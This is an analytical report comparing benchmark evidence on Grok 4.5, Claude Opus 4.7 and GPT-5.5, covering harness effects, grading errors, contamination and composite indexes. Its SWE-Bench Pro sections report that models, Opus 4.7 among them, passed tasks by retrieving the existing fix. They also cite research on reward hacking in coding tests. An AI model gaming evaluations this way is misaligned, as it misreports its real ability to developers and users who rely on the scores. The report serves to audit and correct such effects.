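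That calculation assumes one attempt at each task. Datacurve makes four, and how much the extra attempts reduce the standard error depends on how consistent the model is. Suppose a model always solves 60 of the 113 tasks and always fails the other 53. It scores 53% on every run, so extra runs add no information. But it might solve 50 or 70 of a new set of 113 tasks, so its standard error is still 4.7 points.

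Now suppose the model has a 53% chance of solving each task on each attempt. All the error then comes from luck, and averaging four runs halves it, to about 2.3 points. Real models are in between, since they solve some tasks every time, fail others every time, and get mixed results on the rest.

Datacurve's published margins cover only the variation between runs. The "± 2" for Opus 4.8 shows its four runs gave similar results. It doesn't mean the model would score between 57% and 61% on other software tasks.

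GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 were tested on the same 113 tasks, and tasks that both solve or both fail don't affect GPT-5.5's 14-point lead. If each model had instead attempted a separate set of 113 tasks once, the 95% margin of error on that lead would be nearly 13 points. With shared tasks, the margin would be about ten points if, for example, GPT-5.5 alone solved 22% of them and Grok 4.5 alone solved 8%. These two percentages are invented, but some overlap in which tasks the models solve or fail is almost certain.

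GPT-5.5's lead in mini-SWE-agent is therefore probably real, and so is Grok 4.5's 22-point lead over Opus 4.7 in provider harnesses. The six-point gaps between Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 are too small to show which model is better in either setup, as is GPT-5.5's two-point lead over Grok 4.5 in provider harnesses.

### How much a harness usually matters

Researchers have often measured the effect of a harness by running one model in several harnesses and comparing the scores, but scores also change when the same model runs twice in the same harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured both effects by running seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 software problems, and then repeating many of the runs unchanged.

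Switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. No harness was consistently best. On a set of 447 tasks, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within five points, even allowing for uncertainty. Claude Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, scored 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent.

Opus 4.7's 14-point deficit in Claude Code looks strange next to these results. Liu and Han also cite an earlier study in which the same model's scores differed by only 7.2 points across three harnesses. That study ran each combination once, so some of the difference may have been chance.

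But some pairings of model and harness had large effects. A Qwen model from Alibaba scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Some of its responses had hit a length limit, and OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue. A DeepSeek model, however, scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks. An incompatibility like Qwen's could have lowered the scores of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code or Grok 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han tested neither pairing and did not test Grok Build or Codex at all.

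DeepSWE tasks also require much more code than most SWE-bench Verified problems, which may give the harness more influence. Mini-SWE-agent keeps the full record of an attempt and stops when the record becomes too long for the model. Claude Code shortens the record automatically, which should help on long tasks, so Opus 4.7's low score in Claude Code is harder to explain.

For Grok 4.5, training may be part of the reason. Liu and Han mention research in which models trained on examples from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. SpaceXAI and Cursor trained Grok 4.5 on large amounts of data from Cursor's own tools, which may have prepared it less well for a bare command line. According to the model card, Grok 4.5 scored 83.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Grok Build, so the change of harness may partly explain its lower score later in Cursor's.

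### Which comparison fits the claim

Provider harnesses are arguably the more realistic test, since customers benefit if a company has built better tools. A common harness can also be unfair. Mini-SWE-agent makes every model edit files through a command line, while OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to use special editing tools. VentureBeat noted that this could keep those models from performing at their best.

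Datacurve defended its choice with a trial in which mini-SWE-agent matched or beat the developers' harnesses. The trial used ten SWE-Bench Pro tasks, with one run of each combination. Kim objected that the sample was too small to support the conclusion.

The scores on DeepSWE 1.0 are better evidence, and they mostly support Datacurve. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 scored about 6, 2 and 14 points higher in mini-SWE-agent than in Artificial Analysis's tests with their developers' harnesses. The testers differed, so these gaps don't reflect the harness alone. Still, they give no sign that the simple harness holds back GPT or Claude models, though it may hold back Grok 4.5.

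Musk compared Grok 4.5 with the model Opus 4.7 and didn't mention Claude Code, and programmers can use either model outside its developer's harness. The common harness is therefore the more relevant test of his claim. The two models are probably close on that test, with Opus 4.7 perhaps slightly ahead. The provider results matter more to someone choosing between Grok Build and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and they favor Grok 4.5 by a wide margin.

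Developers have continued to publish DeepSWE scores from different harnesses. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists 65.9% for Grok 4.6, which comes from SpaceXAI's announcement, and does not record the harness. If SpaceXAI used Grok Build, part of the 13-point improvement over Grok 4.5's 53% may come from the harness. Moonshot ran Kimi K3.1 Pro in Claude Code. Alibaba tested a Qwen model in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent and reported the higher score.

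## Checks on the tests themselves

Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.7 come closest on SWE-Bench Pro, where they scored 64.7% and 64.3%, a gap of about three of the test's 731 public tasks. Auditors found in 2026 that the test often graded solutions wrongly, and that Opus 4.7 had passed some tasks by looking up the existing fix, so the scores are too unreliable for such a fine comparison. The near-tie is only weak evidence for Musk's "roughly comparable" claim.

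### How SWE-Bench Pro works

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* at the data company Scale AI from real changes to 41 software projects. For each task, they restored a project to its state before a change, and the model has to reproduce the change. They left out the smallest edits.

One task comes from Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalog, and asks the model to add Google Books as a backup source of book information. The model receives a description of the problem, a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of functions that the tests will call. One requirement is that the program log a warning and skip the book if Google Books returns several results for one ISBN. As in the library example, the grader runs some tests that failed before the original change and others that passed, and all of them must now pass.

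The tasks include lists of requirements because the projects' programmers wrote most of these tests to check their own solutions. When Deng and colleagues withheld the requirements and function names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attributed the drop to tests rejecting valid solutions that took a different form, and acknowledged that the tests can reject correct work even when the lists are provided.

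Besides the 731 public tasks, Scale AI keeps 858 private and has 276 from the private code of startups. To limit contamination (test material in a model's training data), Deng and colleagues took the open-source tasks only from projects with copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. They expected these licenses to keep the code out of commercial training data. The licenses are far from a guarantee of that, and they don't stop a model from finding the fix during the test.

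### Errors in the grading

Datacurve audited SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026, when it launched its competing test, DeepSWE. It drew 30 tasks at random from each test, ran ten combinations of model and setting three times on each task, and used a language model to judge whether the solutions worked. VentureBeat reported that SWE-Bench Pro's grader passed wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and failed correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, a model solved the problem without a helper function that the original programmer had used, but its solution failed because the tests tried to load that function by name.

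Datacurve had a commercial reason to find fault, and its automated judge may have made mistakes. But OpenAI also found serious problems, although it had recommended SWE-Bench Pro earlier in 2026 in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. In July, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described OpenAI's review of all 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 for closer study. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 to be broken, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken. Some tests demanded details that the instructions never mentioned, and others checked too little. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It also had an interest in finding fault, since GPT-5.5 does relatively poorly on SWE-Bench Pro.

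Scale AI had the opposite interest, and in October it and another company, Reflection AI, released a corrected version. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. One repaired task involves listing the applications on a Mac. The instructions led some models to report "Sample.app", but the tests accepted only "Sample".

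Not all of these 480 tasks involved wrong grades. More than half of the repairs changed only the grading files or added a fact about the test environment, and some of the others only reworded the instructions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 23 of 100 sampled tasks in the new version still accept a wrong solution.

Bad grading tends to make models look more alike than they are. VentureBeat put the grader's overall error rate at about a third, so Datacurve's 8.5% and 24% must both be shares of all the attempts it reviewed. If half of those attempts passed, then out of every 100, 41.5 were correct and passed, 24 were correct but failed, 8.5 were wrong but passed, and 26 were wrong and failed. Correct solutions would then pass 63% of the time and wrong ones 25%. If these rates were the same for both models, a model that actually solved ten more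 tasks per hundred would score only about four points higher. A near-tie on SWE-Bench Pro could hide a substantial difference in either direction.

Dan and colleagues give no scores on the corrected version for Grok 4.5, Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so it doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic's later Opus 5 scores 99.4% on it, which leaves little room for higher scores.

### Passes that came from looking up the fix

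Datacurve also found that Opus 4.7 had retrieved the existing fix instead of working out its own in more than 12% of its reviewed attempts on SWE-Bench Pro. These attempts made up about 18% of its passes. The share was 25% for the older Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini models did it about 1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 never did. The test's designers had left the fixes accessible to the models.

Removing 18% of Opus 4.7's passes is not a valid correction to its published score of 64.3%. It would lower the score to 64.3 × 0.82, or about 52.7%, and widen Grok 4.5's lead from 0.4 points to 12.

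Datacurve audited its own runs, but the 64.3% comes from Anthropic's. Retrieval depends on the harness, the instructions and what the model can access, so the rate in Anthropic's runs could have been higher or lower, even zero. Datacurve's 18% is also imprecise. It reviewed about 90 attempts per model on this test, so the 18% represents roughly 11 passes out of 60. The margin of error is about ten points either way, and probably more because the attempts covered only 30 tasks.

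The correction also assumes that the model would have failed every task on which it retrieved the fix, but two later experiments show otherwise. Dan and colleagues describe a frontier model that had copied the reference solution on 351 of the tasks it solved. After they blocked its main source of fixes, the model still passed 237 of those tasks, about two-thirds.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at Cursor, found that 63% of Opus 4.8's successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro had used a retrieved fix. Blocking retrieval cut the model's score from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score would have fallen to about 32% if the model could have solved none of those tasks by itself. Anthropic's published score for Opus 4.8 is 69.2%, which is lower than Cursor's score with retrieval blocked, so there is no sign that retrieval inflated Anthropic's figure.

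Opus 4.6 allows a more direct check. Removing 25% of its passes would lower Anthropic's published score of 53.4% to about 40%. But in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) blocked the main routes to the fixes and still measured 56.7%. Jain found that blocking retrieval changed the same model's score by less than a point.

For Opus 4.7, Jain gives figures only for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test. Blocking retrieval there lowered its score from 84.8% to 80.5%, a loss of about 5% of its passes. The lower figure matches the score Anthropic published. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that Anthropic's SWE-Bench Pro score needs a correction much smaller than 12 points, if any.

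A fair comparison would also need the same audit of Grok 4.5, and none seems to exist. SpaceXAI's setup is unknown, so Grok 4.5 may also have had access to the fixes. The largest drop in Jain's study was for Composer 2.5, the model Cursor trained before Grok 4.5, which fell from 74.7% to 54.0% when retrieval was blocked. If Grok 4.5 lost the same share of its passes, it would score about 47%, below even the "corrected" Opus 4.7. This estimate is no more valid than the Opus 4.7 correction, because Grok 4.5 is a different model and SpaceXAI may have blocked retrieval from the start. Some developers do so; the report on another model, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), explains that its developers changed the official test environment to block retrieval.

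### How far scores move between setups

CAIS ran its tests to compare different companies' models on equal terms. It used the common harness Terminus 2 and also ran the GPT models in Codex. The table lists its results, in percent, alongside the scores the developers reported.

| Model | CAIS, Terminus 2 | CAIS, Codex | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
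| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | – | 51.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | – | 53.4 |

These models are older than the ones in SpaceXAI's charts, but their scores show how much the setup matters on this test. GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' own figures but trails it by 6.2 in Terminus 2. That is a shift of more than ten points, about 25 times the gap between Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.7. Grok 4.5's 6.1-point lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro could also disappear in a different setup, since GPT-5.4's score varies by 7.2 points in the table.

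The effect varies by model. Opus 4.5 scored almost exactly what Anthropic had reported, while the smallest GPT model lost 15 points in Terminus 2. No one seems to have run Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro in the same harness, so it is unclear which of them the published setups favored.

The wording of a benchmark's prompt can affect how a model works. SWE-Bench Pro's prompt included an instruction not to modify any tests. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.7 wrote and ran new tests in only 28% of its attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with over 80% on DeepSWE, which has no such instruction. Checking its work less often may have lowered its SWE-Bench Pro score. Scale AI has since removed the instruction.

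### CursorBench and Grok 4.5's training data

CursorBench is Cursor's own coding test. Epoch AI describes its tasks as ambiguous, multi-file problems from real sessions in Cursor's editor. Cursor's engineers record requests they made to a model, along with the code changes they eventually submitted, according to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026). Because the tasks come from private code, they are unlikely to be in other companies' training data.

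That protection failed for Grok 4.5 because its training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase, as Cursor disclosed in a footnote to its launch post. Cursor acknowledged that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, wrote that "the exact impact is unclear", and left the score out of the launch.

Cursor did not give the snapshot's date, which partly determines how much it helped Grok 4.5. A snapshot newer than some of the tasks could contain their solutions, while one older than all of them would only have taught the model the code's layout and conventions. Cursor's disclosure doesn't establish Handy AI's claim that the training set had "memorized the answers".

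Cursor later published the score anyway, with an asterisk and a warning. On version 3.2 of the test, Cursor lists Grok 4.5 at 66.7%, Opus 4.8 at 62.3% and GPT-5.5 at 58.4%. Opus 4.7 is not listed, but its best score on an earlier version was 64.8%, half a point above GPT-5.5's, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If that gap held, Opus 4.7 would score about 59% on version 3.2, nearly eight points below Grok 4.5. The snapshot could account for anywhere from very little to all of that lead.

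Grok 4.6's score doesn't resolve the question either. tbreak (2026) reported that it scored 69.9% on the same version, and Cursor had promised to remove the snapshot from the training data of future models. A high score without the snapshot would suggest that Grok 4.5 had gained little from it. But Grok 4.6 builds on Grok 4.5, and 9to5Mac reported that SpaceXAI credited its improvement partly to a longer supplemental training run. If SpaceXAI started from Grok 4.5's existing network, Grok 4.6 may have kept whatever Grok 4.5 had learned from Cursor's code.

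Cursor has since revised the test but does not seem to have scored Grok 4.5 on the new versions. Its CursorBench 4.0 results include Grok 4.6 at 41.4% and Grok 4.7 at 46.3%, but not Grok 4.5, Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. For version 4.1, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gives only Grok 4.7's score.

The snapshot should not have affected the tests in SpaceXAI's launch charts, because those tests don't use Cursor's code. Handy AI still gave the incident as one of three reasons not to give any of the charts the benefit of the doubt. The other two were SpaceXAI's reliance on its own harnesses and Grok 4.5's nine-point drop on DeepSWE in a common harness. The incident does justify some caution, because the two companies failed to filter out a codebase that one of them owned and used for testing, and they may have missed other test material too.

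The trillions of tokens of Cursor user data used to train Grok 4.5 could include fixes for SWE-Bench Pro tasks, because people use Cursor's editor on open-source projects, probably including some in the benchmark. There is no evidence that this happened. The fixes could also be in the training data for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, since they were public before any of the three models was trained. Most of what Grok 4.5 learned from Cursor's data is probably ordinary coding skill, which a coding test should measure.

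DeepSWE is less exposed to contamination because its tasks are newer than Grok 4.5's main training data. Scale AI could check for contamination on SWE-Bench Pro using the 858 tasks it keeps private for this purpose. If Grok 4.5's score fell much more than Opus 4.7's between the public tasks and the private ones, contamination would be a likely explanation.

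## Composite indexes

A composite index combines scores from several benchmarks into one number, so a flaw or a lucky run in any single test matters less. On the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in use in July 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 55, and Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored 54. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 is clearly ahead of Grok 4.5, while Opus 4.7 leads Grok 4.5 by less than the margin of error.

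### How the Intelligence Index works

Artificial Analysis runs every test itself and gives all models the same prompts and conditions, so the index avoids the mix of borrowed scores in SpaceXAI's charts. The company revises the tests and weights several times a year. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 with these weights:

| Test | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
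| GDPval-AA v2 | Office and professional work | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks on a command line | 16% |
| τ³-Bench Banking | Customer service at a bank | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions in many subjects | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge (8%) and avoiding wrong answers (4%) | 12% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 6% |
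| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 6% |
| CritPt | Physics reasoning | 6% |

The index is the weighted average of these scores, so a model that gains ten points on Terminal-Bench gains 1.6 points on the index. GDPval-AA produces an Elo rating from pairwise comparisons of the models' work, and Artificial Analysis has to convert this rating to the same scale as the other scores. For AA-Briefcase, a test the company added later, its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the conversion as (rating − 500) / 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%.

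Coding makes up only 24% of the index, through Terminal-Bench and SciCode. The rest covers abilities that SpaceXAI's five launch charts left out, so the index is a better test of whether Grok 4.5 matched Opus 4.7 in general. The weights are a matter of judgment, and someone who only wants help with programming would choose different ones. Contamination is also possible, because only about 20% of the weight in version 4.1 was on private test material. Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled that share in September to make the index harder to game.

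### Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.7 on the same version

On launch day, *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked the model behind Fable 5 (60), Opus 4.8 (56) and GPT-5.5 (55). By 17 July, the new models GPT-5.6 Sol (59) and Moonshot's Kimi K3 (57) had also passed it (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The launch-day announcement included no score for Opus 4.7. A small personal site that republishes the index, vibed lab's *leaderboard*, lists it at 54. That score is almost certainly from version 4.1, because the site also lists GPT-5.5 at 55 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 46, which match the company's scores for that version. On version 4.0, those two models scored 60 and 57. Grok 4.5's fourth place is also consistent with a 54 for Opus 4.7, since a score of 55 or more would have put Grok 4.5 fifth, unless the company left superseded models out of the ranking.

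The published scores are whole numbers, so a tie at 54 could hide a gap of up to a point. The individual tests show where the two models differ. This table has the scores that Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5* and its page for Opus 4.7 listed in December 2026, in percent, for six of the nine tests:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.7 | Grok 4.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.6 | 83.1 | −1.5 |
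| τ³-Bench Banking | 42.1 | 34.6 | +7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42.7 | 42.3 | +0.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.1 | 91.4 | +1.7 |
| AA-LCR | 79.3 | 78.7 | +0.6 |
| CritPt | 15.4 | 12.0 | +3.4 |

With the version 4.1 weights, Grok 4.5 leads by 1.2 index points on these six tests, and 1.05 of those points come from banking. The company later cut banking's weight from 14% to 5%, and that change alone would shrink the lead to about half a point. The sum doesn't match the July index exactly, because the company has updated some of the tests since then, but it supports the tie. On four of the six tests, the models are within two points.

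### Terminal-Bench with more time

The Terminal-Bench row differs from the official leaderboard, where Grok 4.5 is about ten points ahead of Opus 4.7. In Artificial Analysis's runs, Opus 4.7 leads by 1.5 points, or four of the 267 attempts each model made.

Artificial Analysis measured 83.1% for Opus 4.7, while Anthropic reported 66.1%. Both used the Terminus 2 harness, so the harness doesn't explain the difference. One known difference is the time limit, since Artificial Analysis allows at least two hours for every task, even if the benchmark's own limit is shorter. Reasoning effort may also matter, because Artificial Analysis ran Opus 4.7 at "max" and Anthropic may have used a lower setting.

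Grok 4.5's score hardly depends on the setup, since its 81.6% here falls between its results in Grok Build and Cursor's harness. Opus 4.7 seems to solve about as many of these tasks when given enough time, so much of Grok 4.5's lead on the leaderboard probably comes from speed. That fits Musk's claim that Grok 4.5 is roughly equal but faster.

### Why scores from different versions don't compare

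A model's index score can change a lot when Artificial Analysis changes the tests, even though the model stays the same.

| Version | In use in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January to June | 60 | 57 | 53 | – |
| 4.1 | June to August | 55 | 54 | 38 | 54 |
| 4.1.1 | August to September | – | – | 38 | 56 |
| 4.3 | September to October | – | – | – | 39 |

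It is therefore a mistake to compare Opus 4.7's score of 57 from the spring with Grok 4.5's 54 from July. The comparison gives Opus 4.7 a three-point lead that disappears when both scores come from version 4.1. The same mistake with Grok 4.3's score of 53 would make Grok 4.5 look only one point better than its predecessor, when it gained 16 points.

Version 4.1 replaced several tests with others of very different difficulty. Opus 4.7 scores 88.6% on the old telecom customer service test and 34.6% on the banking test that replaced it. Its score on terminal tasks rose from 51.5% on the old set to 83.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Version 4.1 also dropped an instruction-following test and gave agentic tasks more weight. From version 4.0 to 4.1, Opus 4.7 lost three points, GPT-5.5 five, Gemini 3.1 Pro eleven and Grok 4.3 fifteen, so no fixed correction can convert one version's scores into the other's.

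The change in August was smaller and easier to miss. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61, five points above Grok 4.5. That implies a score of about 56 for Grok 4.5, up from 54 in July. Six days before that announcement, Artificial Analysis (2026) had released version 4.1.1, which used new grading models for three tests and updated the banking test. The old banking grader had wrongly marked some attempts in which the model made errors and then recovered.

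Grok 4.5's banking score has risen from 33% at launch to 42.1%. If the new version of the test caused that whole increase, it added about 1.3 points to the index (9.1 × 0.14). The new graders and rounding could account for the rest of the index's increase. Artificial Analysis said that most models moved by less than a point. Besides Grok 4.5, the exceptions include Fable 5, which rose from 60 to 62, and Sonnet 5, which rose from 53 to 55 according to the company's *Grok 4.6 vs Claude Sonnet 5*. Subtracting Grok 4.5's July score from Grok 4.6's August score would give an improvement of seven points, two more than the company found on a single version of the index.

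By late September, Grok 4.5's score had dropped to 39, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*. The tests listed there match version 4.3 of the index, which had replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the much harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. Grok 4.5 solves 81.6% of the tasks in the older test and 10.6% in the newer one.

### The Coding Agent Index

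Artificial Analysis also publishes a Coding Agent Index, which scores each model together with a harness. The index is the plain average of three tests, which in early July were DeepSWE 1.0, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Atlas QnA. In SWE-Atlas QnA, an agent traces how a program works and answers questions about it. Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.5 in Grok Build a score of 76, level with GPT-5.5 in Codex and just below Fable 5 in Claude Code.

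In May, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code scored 67 and GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 65, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Those scores come from the first version of the index, which used a selection of hard SWE-Bench Pro tasks. GPT-5.5 gained about 11 points when the company replaced those tasks with DeepSWE, so Grok 4.5's 76 can't be compared directly with Opus 4.7's 67.

Opus 4.7 seems to have no published score on the version of the index where Grok 4.5 scored 76. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarks de agentes de programación*, the Spanish edition of its results page, charts Opus 4.7 in three harnesses on a later version. That version credits an answer in SWE-Atlas QnA only if it meets every grading criterion, so those results aren't comparable with the 76.

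The missing score can be estimated if the other two tests stayed the same. Each test makes up a third of the index, so GPT-5.5's 11-point gain means it scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE than on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, or 64.3% against about 31%. Opus 4.7 got 40.1% on DeepSWE. If it also scored about 31% on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the swap would have raised its index by three points, to about 70. To reach 76, it would have needed a score of only 13% on those tasks, which is very unlikely for a model that was ahead of GPT-5.5 on the overall index.

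Grok 4.5 was therefore probably ahead of Opus 4.7 on this index, perhaps by six points. But this adds little to the evidence from SpaceXAI's charts, because the index includes the same DeepSWE runs that SpaceXAI used. The 22-point gap on DeepSWE contributes about seven points to the index gap, enough to account for the whole estimated lead. If Opus 4.7's low DeepSWE score mainly reflects a problem with Claude Code, so does its deficit on this index.

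### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An average works only if every model has been tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, can compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough of them overlap. It uses a statistical model similar to item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together, on a single scale.

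For a model with capability *C* and a benchmark with difficulty *D*, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

In an invented example, an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark and 20% on the hard one. Its capability equals the easy benchmark's difficulty, and the formula puts the hard benchmark's difficulty 1.39 units higher. Model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability is 1.39 units above Model A's. The formula predicts that Model B would score 80% on the easy benchmark.

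Real scores never fit this perfectly, so Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all the data. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Some results come from Epoch AI's own tests or independent leaderboards, and others come from developers, who may report only flattering ones. Epoch AI notes that scores can shift when new data arrives, even for models with no new results.

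These are the scores from 1 September 2026, with 90% confidence intervals:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 155.6–159.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 154.1–157.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 |
| Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 152.4–155.9 |

Opus 4.7 is two points ahead of Grok 4.5 on the ECI. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 90% margin on that difference would be about 2.5 points, so the index doesn't clearly separate them. Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year, which makes the lead less than two months of progress. Still, Grok 4.5's best estimate is below even that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

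GPT-5.5's lead over Grok 4.5 is 4.8 points, or about four months of progress. Their intervals don't overlap, so this lead is probably real.

SpaceXAI's models compare better with their competitors on the Intelligence Index than on the ECI. Grok 4.6 matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index in August but is five points behind it on the ECI. The choice of tests may explain the difference. Three agentic tests made up half of the Intelligence Index in versions 4.1 and 4.1.1, and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 mainly on agentic software tasks. The ECI leaves out tests scored by Elo, such as GDPval-AA, and includes mathematics. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model can get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

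### METR's time horizon

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, does not seem to have measured any of the three. As of mid-August 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had no entry for Grok 4.5 and listed Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a result.

METR's time horizon is the task length at which it estimates an AI agent would succeed half the time. To measure task length, METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and security tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task. A horizon of two hours means that the agent has about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human expert two hours, however long the agent itself needs.

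METR says it has limited capacity, usually needs at least one to two weeks for a measurement, and gives priority to models whose results help assess the risks of autonomous AI. The gap is therefore not evidence about the quality of the three models. METR also considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The ECI gives only a rough estimate of a model's time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, Opus 4.7's horizon would be about a third longer than Grok 4.5's, and GPT-5.5's would be nearly twice as long. But the rule is older than all three models, and the uncertainty in their ECI scores carries over to these estimates.

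## Tests of office and professional work

SpaceXAI claimed that Grok 4.5 outperformed comparable models at knowledge work but published no scores to support this. In outside tests, Grok 4.5 scored close to Opus 4.7. Artificial Analysis ran both models on the same versions of four office tests. Grok 4.5 leads on three, two of them by a small margin, and Opus 4.7 leads on the fourth. Grok 4.5 also beats GPT-5.5 on two of the three tests that both have scores for.

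| Test | Results from | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | July | 1543 | – | – | 1600 |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 (Elo) | December | 1388 | 1361 | – | – |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (Elo) | December | 1276 | 1251 | – | – |
| τ³-Banking | July | 33% | – | 31% | – |
| τ³-Banking, updated | December | 42.1% | 34.6% | – | – |
| AA-AnalystAgent | December | 35.0% | 43.8% | – | – |
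| AutomationBench-AA | July | 51.4% | – | 42.1% | 48.5% |
| APEX-Agents | July | 34.2% | – | 38.5% | – |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because several of the tests changed between July and December.

### GDPval-AA and what an Elo gap means

GDPval-AA uses the professional tasks from OpenAI's GDPval. In one example on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the model acts as the sound technician for a touring band and has to draw a stage plot, a one-page diagram that each venue uses to set up before the band arrives. The instructions describe five musicians and what each needs to hear. The drummer, for instance, sings but doesn't use earphones, and wants a loudspeaker at about the ten o'clock position that plays both vocalists. The plot must show all the amplifiers, microphones and loudspeakers as icons, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top.

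A drawing like this has no single right answer for a program to check. Instead, a panel of judges compares two models' work on the same task without knowing which model produced which. All the models work in the same harness, with a command line and a web browser. Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess in which the gap between two ratings gives an expected win rate for the higher-rated side:

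1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

In July, Artificial Analysis rated Grok 4.5 at 1543 and Opus 4.8 at 1600. Under the Elo formula, judges would be expected to prefer the work of the model with this 57-point lead, Opus 4.8, about 58% of the time, or on about 128 of the test's 220 tasks. The ratings don't measure how much better the preferred work was, or whether a client would have accepted either version.

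Musk compared Grok 4.5 with Opus 4.7, which had no rating in the July announcement. Artificial Analysis has run version 2.1 of the test on both models, and Grok 4.5 is 27 points ahead, which gives it an expected win rate of 54%. The published margins of error for the top models on this version are 18 to 27 points either way. If the margins for these two are similar, the margin of error on the difference is at least 25 points, so the lead could easily be chance. Grok 4.5 is behind Opus 4.8 on this test but level with or slightly ahead of Opus 4.7.

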